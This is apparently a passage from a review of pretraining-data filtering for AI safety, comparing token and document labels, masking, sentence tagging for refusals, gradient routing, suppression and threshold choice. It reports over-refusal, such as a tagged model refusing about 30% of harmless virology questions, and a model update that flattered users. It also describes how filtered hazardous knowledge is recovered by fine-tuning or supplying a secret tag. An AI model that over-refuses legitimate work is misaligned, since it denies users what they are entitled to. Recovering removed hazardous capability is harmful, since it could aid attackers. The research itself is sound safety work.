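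### Training a cheaper token classifier

Running the 9-billion-parameter model and its autoencoder over a whole corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used their labels to train a smaller classifier. An ordinary language model processes text only from left to right, so when "virus" starts a sentence, the model may lack the context to distinguish a medical virus from a computer virus. They therefore trained one model from left to right and another from right to left, apparently with 224 million parameters each. Half of the training text for these models came from PubMed, a database of medical papers, and half from educational web pages. They then trained a linear probe on the two models' joined activations for each token, using 8.2 million labelled tokens, half of them medical.

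The probe scored an F1 of 0.894 on web text, compared with 0.812 for a probe on ModernBERT-large, a 395-million-parameter general-purpose model that also uses context from both directions. The largest gain, from 0.834 to 0.880, came from replacing a small model trained to fill in hidden words with a pair of 61-million-parameter models, one reading forward and one backward, although the pair was also nearly twice as large. Better classifiers also made better filters when Rathi and Radford set each one to flag exactly 20% of tokens. But F1 measures agreement with the autoencoder's labels, so a biology term that both the labels and the probe wrongly treat as medical counts as correct.

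A developer without a suitable autoencoder can use a simpler method that starts with labels for whole documents or sentences. Rathi and Radford had Claude produce these labels, gave every token the label of the text around it, and trained a probe on the result. The probe's predictions for individual tokens were only slightly worse, and so was the filter, although the gap grew with model size. Token classifiers were also less affected by poor labels. A strong model trained on a weak model's labels became more accurate than the weak model when the labels were for tokens, but less accurate when they were for documents.

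By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 2 operations per parameter to read a token and 6 to train on it. Filtering with two 224-million-parameter models would therefore add about 8% to the compute needed to train a model with 1.8 billion parameters, but only 0.2% for one with 70 billion. The developer can't save much compute by filtering only the later part of training, because starting 40% of the way through made the filter about ten times less effective.

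### Masking tokens or removing them

Suppose a label flags "warfarin" in the sentence "She took warfarin before the flight to Denver." With loss masking, the model can still use the word to predict what follows, but removal replaces the word with a placeholder.

Masking keeps the sentence intact, so the model gets full context for the harmless words. It may also learn part of a flagged word's meaning from the text that follows. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in otherwise harmless text. Wrongly flagging a term such as "enzyme" does less damage under masking, because the model can still learn how the word relates to the text after it.

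Removing tokens is harder to undo than masking them. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model's medical loss. The model trained with tokens removed needed about four times as much medical text as the one trained with tokens masked, and nearly nine times as much as the one trained on filtered documents. Masking is probably the better choice for a label with many false alarms, unless the developer plans to publish the model's weights and expects people to retrain it.

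### What token filtering saved

To compare the two kinds of label fairly, Rathi and Radford varied each one's threshold to filter between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting and measured its loss on medical and biology papers. At equal medical loss, the models trained with token filtering had lower biology loss.

The biology test may have missed some of the damage, making token filtering look more precise than it was. Rathi and Radford also used the autoencoder method to remove unrelated tokens from their test texts. If the method mislabeled a biology term as medical, the filter would have hidden it during training, and the test would have left it out too.

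They also tested the 1.8-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions, which don't have this problem. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no effect on other subjects. If the biology test was the usual pair of MMLU subjects, it had 454 questions and, by the formula given earlier, a margin of error of about 5 points. The true biology loss could therefore be close to zero or several times larger than the measured one.

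Glarou and Jaggi's results are less favourable. They compared a document filter that deleted 20% of tokens with a token filter that replaced 15% (20% for the largest model). The table shows how much each raised the loss on correct answers to medical and biology questions, compared with no filter.

| Parameters | Document filter: medicine | Document filter: biology | Token filter: medicine | Token filter: biology |
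|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 0.49 | 2.39 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 0.30 | 2.47 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 0.40 | 2.61 | 0.72 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 0.44 | 3.04 | 1.01 |

The token filter removed about twice as much medical ability as the document filter with the same amount of text or less, but it also did about twice as much damage in biology. It was hardly more selective, as measured by the rise in biology loss as a share of the rise in medical loss. That share was 24% to 35% with the document filter and 25% to 33% with the token filter.

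This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford, because the two filters weren't matched on medical loss. A document filter strict enough to match the token filter would have to delete many more documents, and a growing share of them would be about biology. But the result shows that switching to token labels won't reduce near-domain loss by itself. The developer also has to set the threshold so that the new filter removes no more of the target than necessary.

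Token labels may also help with quality filtering. In *SELECting over Tokens*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to mark each token as informative or noise. It kept 17% more tokens than the best set of hand-written rules, and models trained on the result scored over 1% higher on average. The extra text may not come from the groups a quality label tends to exclude, so a developer would still have to audit the classifier by dialect and subject.

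### When the labels are wrong

Rathi and Radford tested how much accuracy matters by randomly flipping some of their token classifier's labels. The classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder on 11% of tokens. If a share *r* of its labels flip, the error rate becomes:

error rate = 0.11 × (1 − r) + 0.89 × r

Flipping 10% of the labels raises their error rate from 11% to about 19%. Small increases like this weakened the filter a lot at first, but further errors made less difference once the labels were poor.

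Random flips are a poor model of an over-inclusive label because they leave medical tokens in the training data and spread false alarms evenly over cooking, history and biology. An over-inclusive label misses few medical tokens, and its false alarms concentrate in the near domain. The experiment is therefore better evidence about harm from misses than about harm from false alarms.

A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold to catch more of the target text. Rathi and Radford tried this with loss masking on models of up to 521 million parameters. As the models grew, aggressive filtering gave a better combination of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere. Their explanation is that an aggressive filter removes nearly all of the medical text and most of the rest, and a large enough model can learn enough from what remains. The stricter filters still lowered performance on both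 medical and non-medical text.

### Whether scale makes over-inclusion affordable

Whether scale compensates for a broad label depends partly on which models are compared. A large filtered model may match a small unfiltered one in biology knowledge, but it would have less than an unfiltered model of its own size, which the developer could have trained instead. The relevant loss is the gap between two models of the same size, and experiments described earlier suggest that this gap can grow as models get larger when a filter removes a specialized field.

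There is good evidence that models can perform well on average with less text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* found that, across a wide range of computing budgets, training on an aggressively filtered dataset up to ten times could beat a single pass through a dataset ten times larger. Repetition lets a model learn more from the text that remains after filtering, but it can't restore a fact that appears only in deleted documents.

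Suppose a label removes a share *r* of the harmless documents in a field, and *n* harmless documents in that field contain a particular fact. If the errors are independent, the chance that all *n* are removed is rⁿ.

| Documents with the fact | Half removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 13% | 73% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% |
| 100 | about 0 | 0.003% |

Even the 90% filter is harmless by this measure for photosynthesis, which thousands of pages explain. But if only three papers describe a rare enzyme, the filter will probably delete all three, leaving nothing about the enzyme for a model of any size to learn from. The real risk is higher than the table shows, because papers on the same enzyme use the same terms, so a classifier that flags one will tend to flag the others. A larger corpus helps only if it contains new documents about the enzyme.

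The remaining text is also a biased sample. A classifier removes the documents most similar to the target and keeps the least similar, so magazine articles about viruses may stay in while the methods sections of harmless virology papers don't. If filtering on a toxicity label also removes 90% of the writing in a dialect, the remaining 10% will tend to be the part closest to standard English. A larger model could learn that 10% thoroughly and still do badly at ordinary conversation in the dialect.

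Developers may also face more pressure to over-filter as models grow. Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models need more accurate classifiers, because other experiments found that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. Those experiments studied deliberate attacks, and the result may not apply to ordinary knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their own models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, their model trained with token removal was only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with 1/30 for document filtering. The 1/7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation, since the matching unfiltered model would be smaller than any in their main series. Rathi and Radford also accept that much larger models might learn dangerous skills from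 the few examples that slip through. If so, developers would have to lower their thresholds as models grew, which would remove more harmless text.

Common biology dominates the averages that Rathi and Radford report, so they can't settle whether scale protects rare subjects. A developer could test this by counting how many documents mention each of several thousand near-domain facts before and after filtering, then grouping the facts by how many documents survive. The developer could then train pairs of filtered and unfiltered models at three or four sizes and measure the gap between them in each group. If scale compensates for the label's errors, the gap should shrink in every group as the models grow. If it shrinks only for facts with hundreds of surviving documents, a larger model won't make up for the errors on rare subjects. Even without the training runs, the counts would show which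 subjects have almost no text left, so the developer could revise the definition or the classifier's training set to fix those first.

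## Keeping the flagged text and using the label another way

Even a carefully narrowed label will flag some harmless text, but a developer doesn't have to delete what it flags. The developer can instead use the label to show the model which sentences not to imitate, or to choose which part of the network learns from a document. The harm from wrongly flagging harmless text depends on the method, and with one of these methods it may be greater than with deletion.

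### Tagging sentences by toxicity

Tagging training text is usually called conditional training. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried this with a toxicity classifier called Detoxify. They put a "good" tag before each sentence that passed and a "bad" tag before each one that didn't, then trained a model with 124 million parameters on all of the text. To generate text with the trained model, the developer starts the prompt with the good tag.

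The tagged model's writing had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, about 13 times lower than the 0.0141 for a model trained without tags. Detoxify both set the tags and scored the output, so the method probably looks better than it is. The tagged model did slightly better than the untagged one at predicting the last word of a passage, and about as well on a set of language tests after fine-tuning. A model trained on filtered documents did worse on both.

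The model still learns facts and vocabulary from a harmless sentence tagged as bad. Each sentence has its own tag, so the error doesn't affect the rest of the document. The false alarm mainly affects what the model writes. If the classifier often flags African American English, as Sap's classifiers did, the model could learn to read the dialect but almost never use it. Korbak and colleagues didn't compare dialects, but found that the model trained with tags used a narrower range of words than the one trained without them. This could reflect a loss of writing styles as well as abuse.

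Tagging worked less well in their experiment on Python code, where the bad tag marked lines that broke a style guide. The tagged model solved fewer programming problems than the untagged one, and filtering did at least as well as tagging. A label for style violations is closer to a quality label than to a toxicity label, so tagging low-quality text may also make a model less capable.

### Tagging hazardous sentences so that the model can refuse

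Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, used a tag to control refusals. They took models that could already follow instructions and trained them further in two stages. The first stage used 10,000 general documents and 5,000 of the hazardous biology papers that came with WMDP-Bio. In the biology papers, they put a special tag before each sentence that scored as hazardous.

In the second stage, the team fine-tuned the model on 2,000 questions about the hazardous material, each followed by the tag and the answer. For 500 of these, they added a second version that left out the tag and gave a refusal instead of the answer. They also included about 7,000 ordinary questions and conversations. Users never receive the tag, so the model should refuse their questions about the hazardous material. The team thought that a model that has learned the answer to a question can base its refusal on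 that answer, instead of refusing anything that sounds like virology.

The table shows results for a model with 14 billion parameters that had to write its own answers. The virology questions come from MMLU and are harmless. RMU is an unlearning method that tries to remove knowledge from a trained model by disrupting how the model represents hazardous text.

| Training | Hazardous: refused | Hazardous: correct | Virology: refused | Virology: correct |
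|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5% | 42.7% | 0.0% | 34.3% |
| Tags and refusals | 87.9% | 5.3% | 30.1% | 29.5% |
| Refusals only | 94.7% | 2.0% | 48.2% | 21.7% |
| RMU | 0.4% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 24.7% |

Compared with refusal training alone, tagging cut refusals of harmless virology questions by 18 points and refusals of hazardous ones by 7. That tradeoff is good for a developer with many virologist users, but the model still refused almost a third of their questions. The comparison used only 166 virology questions and one training run per method, so the gap could easily be several points larger or smaller.

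The tags were fairly crude. Lee and colleagues scored each sentence by whether it was closer in meaning to sentences with laboratory terms, such as "plasmid" and "CRISPR", or to sentences with clinical terms, such as "patient" and "mortality". This method tagged 40.5% of the sentences in the hazardous papers, including one that lists the immune cells that control Epstein–Barr virus, a very common infection.

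Such mistakes seem to cause unnecessary refusals more than a loss of knowledge. In a multiple-choice version of the test, the trained model got 45.2% of virology questions right without the tag and refused 25.3%. With the tag, it refused none and got 53.6% right, the same as the original model. The unnecessary refusals may also come from the fine-tuning questions, since the model refused more virology questions when the team trained it on refusals alone.

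However, over-inclusive tagging did reduce accuracy on virology when the team lowered the threshold until 86% of the sentences had tags. The model gave more correct answers to hazardous questions when they tagged only 25%. Multiple-choice results were best when the threshold for tagging matched the hazard scores of the fine-tuning questions. For written answers, the best setting tagged about 64.5% of sentences. A developer should therefore tune the tags and the refusal questions together.

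The team also tested whether hazardous knowledge helps a model refuse selectively. They varied the share of correct answers in the fine-tuning data from 30% to 100%. Models that ended up with more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. This supports the worry that a filtered model will be poor at distinguishing harmful questions from harmless ones. The evidence about filtering is indirect, because every model was trained on the same hazardous papers.

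For a cybersecurity version, the team added nearly 3,000 harmless security questions to the fine-tuning data, because the model would otherwise tend to refuse ordinary security work too. A developer with a broad label will probably need such examples in any field where attackers and defenders use the same terms.

### Steering flagged text into removable parameters

Training normally uses a gradient, which gives the change to each parameter that would improve the model's prediction. Every document can change every parameter. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) used labels to block some of these changes, so that flagged text mostly changed one chosen part of the network. They deleted that part after training.

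This method can still work when the label misses some target documents, because of an effect the team calls absorption. The flagged documents train the removable part to predict text on the target concept. When the network trains on an unflagged document about the same concept, all of it is active, and the removable part already predicts much of the text correctly. This leaves less error to correct, so the rest of the network learns less from the document. With a filter, a missed document trains the whole model like any other text.

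Cloud and colleagues tested this on small models trained on children's stories, targeting stories that mention forests or trees. When some of those stories were unlabeled, routing removed more of the model's ability to predict such stories than filtering did. When all of them were labeled, filtering resisted later retraining better than routing did. Routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and this harm grew with the amount of text routed, so a broader label would do more harm.

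Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking, which divides the corpus into three groups:

1. Text that is confidently on target changes only the removable parameters.
2. Text that is confidently harmless trains the rest of the network with the removable parameters switched off, so that the rest learns to work alone.
3. Text without a confident label trains the whole network normally.

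In their bilingual experiment, the team left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable parameters, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. The leakage also shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, although these models are tiny.

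They checked the explanation by measuring how strongly each kind of text would change each group of parameters in a trained model. Even without blocking, Spanish text would have changed the removable parameters much more than English text would. The difference was much smaller in the other parameters, so absorption may not be the whole explanation.

False alarms do more harm with routing. A harmless document with a target label can change only the removable parameters, so when the developer deletes them, the model loses what it learned from that document, unless it learned the same thing from others. The safe version of the model loses about as much as if the document had been filtered out.

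Absorption may also spread the loss to harmless text with no label. In one of Cloud's experiments, the team routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's activations, but "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" ended up closely aligned with that dimension too. This helps when the label missed related text that is hazardous. But if a developer routes work on enhancing viruses to one part of a model, knowledge of vaccine research could end up there too.

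A test on virology shows how imprecise the deletion can be. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, including "DNA", "cell" and "vaccine", in a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting the chosen part raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages. A little fine-tuning on web pages, followed by an attempt to restore the virology with two hazardous papers, reversed most of this damage, but the loss was still 0.18 higher on the hazardous papers and 0.03 higher on web pages. The team didn't report a separate score for harmless biology.

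### How gradient masking compares with filtering

Shilov and colleagues compared their method with the weak and strict Wikipedia filters described earlier. They converted each loss to a compute penalty, which is how much less computing power an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. A penalty of 5% corresponds roughly to a compute ratio of 0.95, and a negative penalty means the model did better than the unfiltered one.

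| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (the target) | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth science | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General subjects | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The paper also gives the 5% as 6% in places. It is a small loss, but both filters improved performance on general subjects.

The team concludes that masking gives a better trade-off than either filter, because the masked model is worse at biology than the filtered models at any given loss on other subjects. That is true, but the weak filter's model matches the masked model on medicine and related subjects only if its training stops partway through. A developer would normally choose between fully trained models, and in that comparison the weak filter did far less harm than masking to performance on those subjects.

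The choice depends on how much the extra removal matters. The weak filter left the model as good at biology as an unfiltered model trained with 5% of the computing power, and masking reduced that to 1%. That difference could matter a lot for weapons knowledge, but it doesn't seem to justify the extra loss in medicine if the target is only mildly dangerous. Some of the loss on medical articles may be intended, since those articles contain biology.

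The team also varied the label's error rates in the bilingual experiment. Masking removed more Spanish than filtering did unless the label found every Spanish story. Filtering generally gave lower loss on English, but its lead narrowed as the labels got worse. The false alarms were English children's stories, and plenty of similar ones stayed in the corpus. False alarms concentrated in a small field such as virology would probably do more harm.

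### Training against flagged text

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, first uses the filter described earlier to remove medical documents amounting to 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step in the opposite direction on the highest-scoring of the removed documents, so that the model predicts them less well.

Suppression is meant to make the removed knowledge harder to restore. At about one billion parameters, a model trained only on filtered data needed 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to regain the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. With suppression, a model needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many. At 113 million parameters, suppression raised the number of tokens needed only threefold.

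Suppression also raised the loss on biology questions more than filtering alone did. The table compares these increases with the figures given earlier for the document filter.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Added by suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.49 | 1.01 | 0.52 |
| 224 million | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| 521 million | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1,030 million | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.15 |

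The extra harm shrinks as models get larger, but Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker setting for the largest model, which probably explains part of the drop at that size. Suppression was also more selective than filtering in relative terms. In the largest model, the rise in biology loss was 14% of the rise in medical loss, compared with 35% for filtering alone.

A false alarm may harm the model twice. The filter removes a harmless document, and if the document scores high enough, suppression then trains the model to predict similar text badly. Glarou and Jaggi point out this risk but didn't test how sensitive the method is to it. Suppression used only the top 5% of tokens by score, which should contain fewer false alarms than the full 20%. A developer could measure the second harm by adding harmless biology documents to only the deleted set in one run and to both the deleted and suppression sets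 in another, then comparing the models on those documents' subjects.

The results also depend on how the training algorithm handles its running averages of past gradients. Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for learning and suppression. When they used the same averages for both in a small model, loss on biology abstracts rose by 25.60 instead of 0.57, while loss on general web text hardly changed.

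Korbak and colleagues also tried training against flagged sentences. This reduced toxicity, but the model became very poor at predicting the last word of an ordinary passage. The same method didn't cause this problem when the flagged text was personal information, so the damage seems to depend on how much the flagged text has in common with ordinary writing.

### Giving different users different access

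Masking can produce two models from one training run, because the developer can keep a copy from before the deletion. Vetted users, such as biosecurity researchers, could use the full version while everyone else gets the safe one. The vetted users would still benefit from harmless text that was mislabeled.

In practice, the full version can be poor even when the safe version is good. With Shilov and colleagues' standard settings, the full version had an 85% compute penalty on biology because so few parameters were free to learn it. Looser settings cut that penalty to 30%, but the safe version then kept more of the target knowledge than with either filter, with a penalty of 88% on biology.

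Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several fields by adding a small module for each one to the network. A developer can switch each module on or off for each user, so one training run can replace five separately filtered models. On children's stories divided by topic, models with a topic's module switched on had a compute ratio of 0.95 on that topic, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models. On the remaining stories, the ratio was 0.94 for the models with modules and 0.96 for the filtered models. When between four and 20 topics shared a fifth of the data, the ratio on the remaining stories was lower, at around 0.88 throughout.

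In the model trained on virology, security and other real fields, flagged text could change the shared parameters half the time. The version that everyone uses could therefore still learn from a wrongly labelled page, but also from a hazardous one.

A developer could also leave dual-use reference material out of the model and put it in a library that only approved users' sessions can search. O'Brien's filtered models could use passages they were given, so this could work for looking up facts. It would be less useful for tasks that depend on broad background knowledge, because the model might not identify the right document to look up. Retrieval would make some errors much easier to fix, since the developer could move a wrongly restricted textbook to the open library without retraining the model.

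### Whether the knowledge can be drawn out again

If flagged text is kept, someone may extract the knowledge it contains from the model, and this risk is greatest with tags. When Lee and colleagues supplied the tag, their model answered 80.4% of the hazardous multiple-choice questions correctly, slightly more than the original model's 79.2%. Anyone who has the weights and knows the tag could do the same.

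They reply that the method is only for models that users reach through a company's servers, where the company controls the tag. When a user simply typed the tag into a question, the model refused 88.8% of the time. After extra training against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, the model answered only 1.3% of the hazardous questions correctly without the tag, but still 43.6% with it. The protection therefore depends on the company keeping the model's weights from being stolen.

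To test for toxicity, Korbak and colleagues had another model write increasingly provocative prompts over ten rounds. The tagged model's toxicity rose with no sign of levelling off, although it stayed up to ten times lower than the untagged model's. The model trained without the flagged text also became more toxic with each round.

Deleting the removable parameters is a stronger safeguard, because the safe version no longer contains them. Shilov and colleagues had to retrain the masked model on 92 million tokens of biology to bring its biology performance back to the unfiltered level. The strictly filtered model also needed 92 million, the weakly filtered one 85 million, and a model treated with RMU only 13 million. However, the full version remains as dangerous as an unfiltered model, and a developer who uses switchable modules has to keep all of them secure.

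Suppression makes recovery harder but doesn't prevent it. Even for DETER's largest model, recovery took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of its pretraining data, which is still little work for a determined attacker. None of these methods stops a user from pasting in a hazardous document, and Shilov and colleagues expect theirs to be as vulnerable to this as filtering. Tags are therefore not adequate protection for hazardous knowledge in a model whose weights will be published, but they may be a reasonable choice for a hosted model whose users need the near domain.

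Several methods have no measurements of the three costs, so the table includes general performance. A blank means the experiments described here give no figure.

| Method | General performance | Near-domain knowledge | Some groups' writing | Recognizing and refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging by toxicity | About the same as ordinary training on language tests | | | |
| Tagging hazardous sentences | Non-science MMLU 89.2%, up from 79.4% | Virology answers 29.5% correct, down from 34.3% | | Refuses 87.9% of hazardous and 30.1% of virology questions |
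| Gradient routing | Web loss up 0.03 after repair | | | |
| Selective gradient masking | 5% compute penalty | 38% compute penalty | | |
| Switchable modules | Compute ratio 0.94 on stories (filtering: 0.96) | | | |
| Filtering and suppression, largest model | Web loss up 0.01 | Biology answer loss up 0.59 (filtering alone: 0.44) | | |
| Retrieval for approved users | | | | |

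## Deciding how much benign text to give up

A developer who deletes flagged text, instead of tagging it or routing it to removable parameters, has to decide how many harmless documents to lose for each hazardous one removed. Any threshold implies a number, even if the developer never considered one, and a short calculation gives that number.

### From costs to a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a document is hazardous, H the cost of keeping a hazardous document and B the cost of removing a benign one. Keeping the document costs pH on average, and removing it costs (1 − p)B. Removal is the cheaper choice when

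pH > (1 − p)B

which rearranges to

p > B / (B + H)

If keeping a hazardous document is nine times as bad as losing a benign one, the developer should remove every document with more than a 10% chance of being hazardous. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so the developer doesn't have to measure how bad either mistake is on its own. A threshold of *t* is right only if H/B = (1 − t)/t, where H is the harm of keeping a hazardous document and B is the harm of losing a benign one, so the developer can also use an existing threshold to work out the ratio it implies.

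In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues used classifier thresholds of 0.5 and 0.0105. By this rule, 0.5 implies that keeping a hazardous document is as bad as losing a benign one, while 0.0105 implies that it is about 94 times as bad (0.9895/0.0105). Their strictest filter used only the blocklist, so it also removed documents that would have scored below 0.0105, which implies an even higher ratio for those documents.

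The team didn't choose its thresholds this way. They say they kept tuning to a minimum to avoid overfitting. The figure of 94 therefore follows from the thresholds they chose, and they may not agree with it.

For Chen's filter, which had a threshold of 0.939, the same calculation implies that losing a benign document is about 15 times as bad as keeping one about weapons. Probably nobody on Chen's team would accept that ratio. More likely, the classifier's scores weren't probabilities.

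### When a score isn't a probability

The rule needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 1% of the documents with a score of 0.01 really are hazardous. A classifier can lose its calibration when hazardous documents are rarer in the corpus than in its training set. If nothing else differs between the two, the correction is

true odds = odds from the score × (odds of hazard in the corpus / odds of hazard in the training set)

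O'Brien's training set had 67,517 hazardous documents and 130,667 others, so the odds that a document was hazardous were 0.52. Among the web documents that the blocklist flagged, the odds were only 0.13 according to Llama's labels. Correcting for this difference divides the odds implied by a score by about four, so a score of 0.0105 on a flagged document would mean a probability of about 0.26%. Using 0.0105 as the threshold would then treat keeping a hazardous document as about 380 times as bad as removing a benign one, up from 94 times without the correction. For a threshold of 0.5, the ratio rises from 1 to about 4.

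These figures are rough because web documents differ from the training papers in many other ways. The classifier also scored long documents in chunks, so even calibrated scores wouldn't give the probability for a whole document.

A developer can avoid the problem by using the expert readings from precision sampling. The rule is to remove a score band if H/B is greater than the band's number of benign documents per hazardous one. In the invented example earlier, the lowest band had about 32 benign documents per hazardous one, with an interval from 15 to 70. A developer who puts H/B at 94 should remove that band, and one who puts it at 10 should keep it. A developer who puts it at 40, inside the interval, needs to have more documents read before deciding.

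### Why the costs don't add up document by document

The rule gives every hazardous document the same penalty H regardless of the rest of the corpus, but models learn from many documents together. Suppose 100 documents describe the same dangerous protocol, and a model has an independent 10% chance of learning it from each one. With *n* documents left, the model's chance of learning it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

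| Recall of the filter | Documents left | Chance the model learns the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | almost 100% |
| 50% | 50 | 99.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 65% |
| 98% | 2 | 19% |

Removing the first 50 documents barely lowers the chance, while removing the next 48 lowers it by 80 percentage points. A filter with 50% recall may therefore be worse than no filter, because the developer loses benign text for almost no gain in safety. These numbers are invented, and real models don't learn this neatly. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering.

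The losses from removing benign documents can't simply be added together either, as the rare enzyme example showed. A developer could allow for this by giving B a higher value where few documents on a subject survive. If H is 94 times the ordinary B, but losing a paper on a rare enzyme is 20 times as bad as losing an ordinary paper, the threshold for that paper rises from about 1% to 18%. This doesn't help much when the rare subject is itself dangerous. The last surviving papers on an obscure virus may be the most valuable to a vaccine researcher and also the most useful to an attacker. H and B then rise together, and the threshold stays about the same.

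The rule also assumes that a hazardous document has no legitimate value. If removing any document, hazardous or not, loses B in value, the condition becomes p > B/H. This makes almost no difference when H is 94 times B, but when H equals B, the developer shouldn't remove anything.

Finally, nobody knows how to measure H. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that research hasn't established which training content leads to which capabilities. Casper and colleagues ask whether dangerous capabilities could emerge from benign documents that pass a filter. For a catastrophe, H is a tiny probability multiplied by enormous damage, so people who disagree about the probability by a factor of 1,000 will disagree about the threshold by nearly as much. Anyone who treats the damage as infinite gets a threshold of zero and has to delete the whole corpus.

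A developer can still use the rule to reject thresholds that imply a ratio nobody would defend. Comparing whole filters by paired training is a better way to choose among the rest, since the measured scores already include the effects of repetition and rarity.

### Who bears each cost

The rule adds up harms without regard to who bears them. An attack with an engineered virus could harm almost anyone, so the risk from keeping a hazardous document is spread over a very large population. Removing benign documents mostly harms virologists, medical students and other people who need the near domain. With a toxicity label, it harms the groups whose writing is removed.

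Suppose a filter improves a model's answers by 2 points for 99% of its users and worsens them by 30 points for the other 1%. The average rises by 1.98 − 0.30 = 1.68 points. A second filter that improved everyone's answers by 1.5 points would raise the average less, although many people would think it fairer.

Toxicity labels complicate this decision because the harm from keeping abusive text is also concentrated. The people insulted in a model's output often belong to the same groups whose conversations the filter removes, so the developer is trading one harm to them against another. The developer can ask members of those groups whether they think one is worse.

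The developer's incentives may also distort the choice. An attack that used the developer's model would make headlines, while a student who got a poor answer about immunology would probably never know that a filter was responsible. This favours low thresholds for labelling text as hazardous. Commercial pressure for good benchmark scores favours higher thresholds, but only for the subjects that benchmarks cover.

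### The case for over-filtering severe hazards

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much, mainly because later safeguards are weaker for models with public weights. A company that hosts a model can screen messages, block abusive users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. As Casper and colleagues recount, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because its weights are public and people download it over 3 million times a month. Anyone with a copy can also switch off the external filters. Keeping a hazardous document in the training data is therefore a more serious mistake if the developer plans to publish the weights.

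Filtering also makes a model comparatively hard to retrain for harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as ten times more effective against such retraining than defences added after training, but adds that filtering may affect beneficial capabilities. O'Brien's filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology papers. The team also tested circuit breaking, a method that disrupts how a trained model processes hazardous text, and found that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo it.

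Removing too much text seems easier to fix than removing too little. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover that a filter has failed only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. A developer who removed too much can train the finished model on the missing benign text, but must first separate it from the hazardous documents in the deleted set, which the label had already failed to do.

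There are good replies to the argument from weak safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning isn't very much, because an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think collecting suitable text would be harder, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. A well-funded group could pay that. None of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with passages that contained the answers. If filtering prevents less harm than its supporters suppose, it justifies giving up less benign text.

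*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that filtering does not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. This is true of the benchmarks in the studies it cites, but an over-inclusive label mostly harms performance on related tasks.

The case for over-filtering also depends on whether a low threshold is the only way to get high recall. Severe hazards justify removing nearly all the target text, but they don't justify using a poor classifier if a better one would find the same text with fewer false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues expect better classification to be a tractable engineering problem. If they are right, over-filtering is a reasonable temporary measure for an open-weight model, and a developer should have to justify it again for each new model.

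### Whether better averages can make up for excluding a group

Dodge and colleagues treat the exclusion of minority voices from C4 as a harm in itself, as well as a cause of worse models. A stronger version of this view holds that no improvement in average scores can make up for the exclusion, because the improvement mostly benefits people other than those whose language was removed, and the people who benefit have no way to compensate those who lose. For example, if a medical chatbot misinterprets someone's dialect, its better answers to other people don't help that person.

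Taken literally, this position would rule out almost any filter, because every filter removes some groups' writing at a higher rate than others'. It would even rule out removing spam if spammers imitated one dialect more than another. Leaving the corpus unfiltered may also harm the same groups, by teaching a model to insult them. And people don't always benefit from having their writing in a corpus, especially if it is a private conversation that someone copied without permission.

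These replies apply to an absolute ban but not to a limit. A developer could decide in advance that no filter may raise the loss on any group's harmless text by over 0.05 nats more than it raises the loss on the reference group's, then choose the best filter that meets this condition. The number would be arbitrary, and the developer could check compliance only for groups with enough test text. But the limit would prevent a small gain for most users from outweighing a large harm to a few, which the threshold rule allows.

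The limit is harder to defend for severe hazards. If a hazard filter removed many documents from one region's public health agencies, few people would want the developer to keep instructions for a weapon just to meet the limit. The developer could instead have experts read that region's documents, which would cost money but avoid having to choose between losing benign documents and keeping the instructions.

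### The censorship argument

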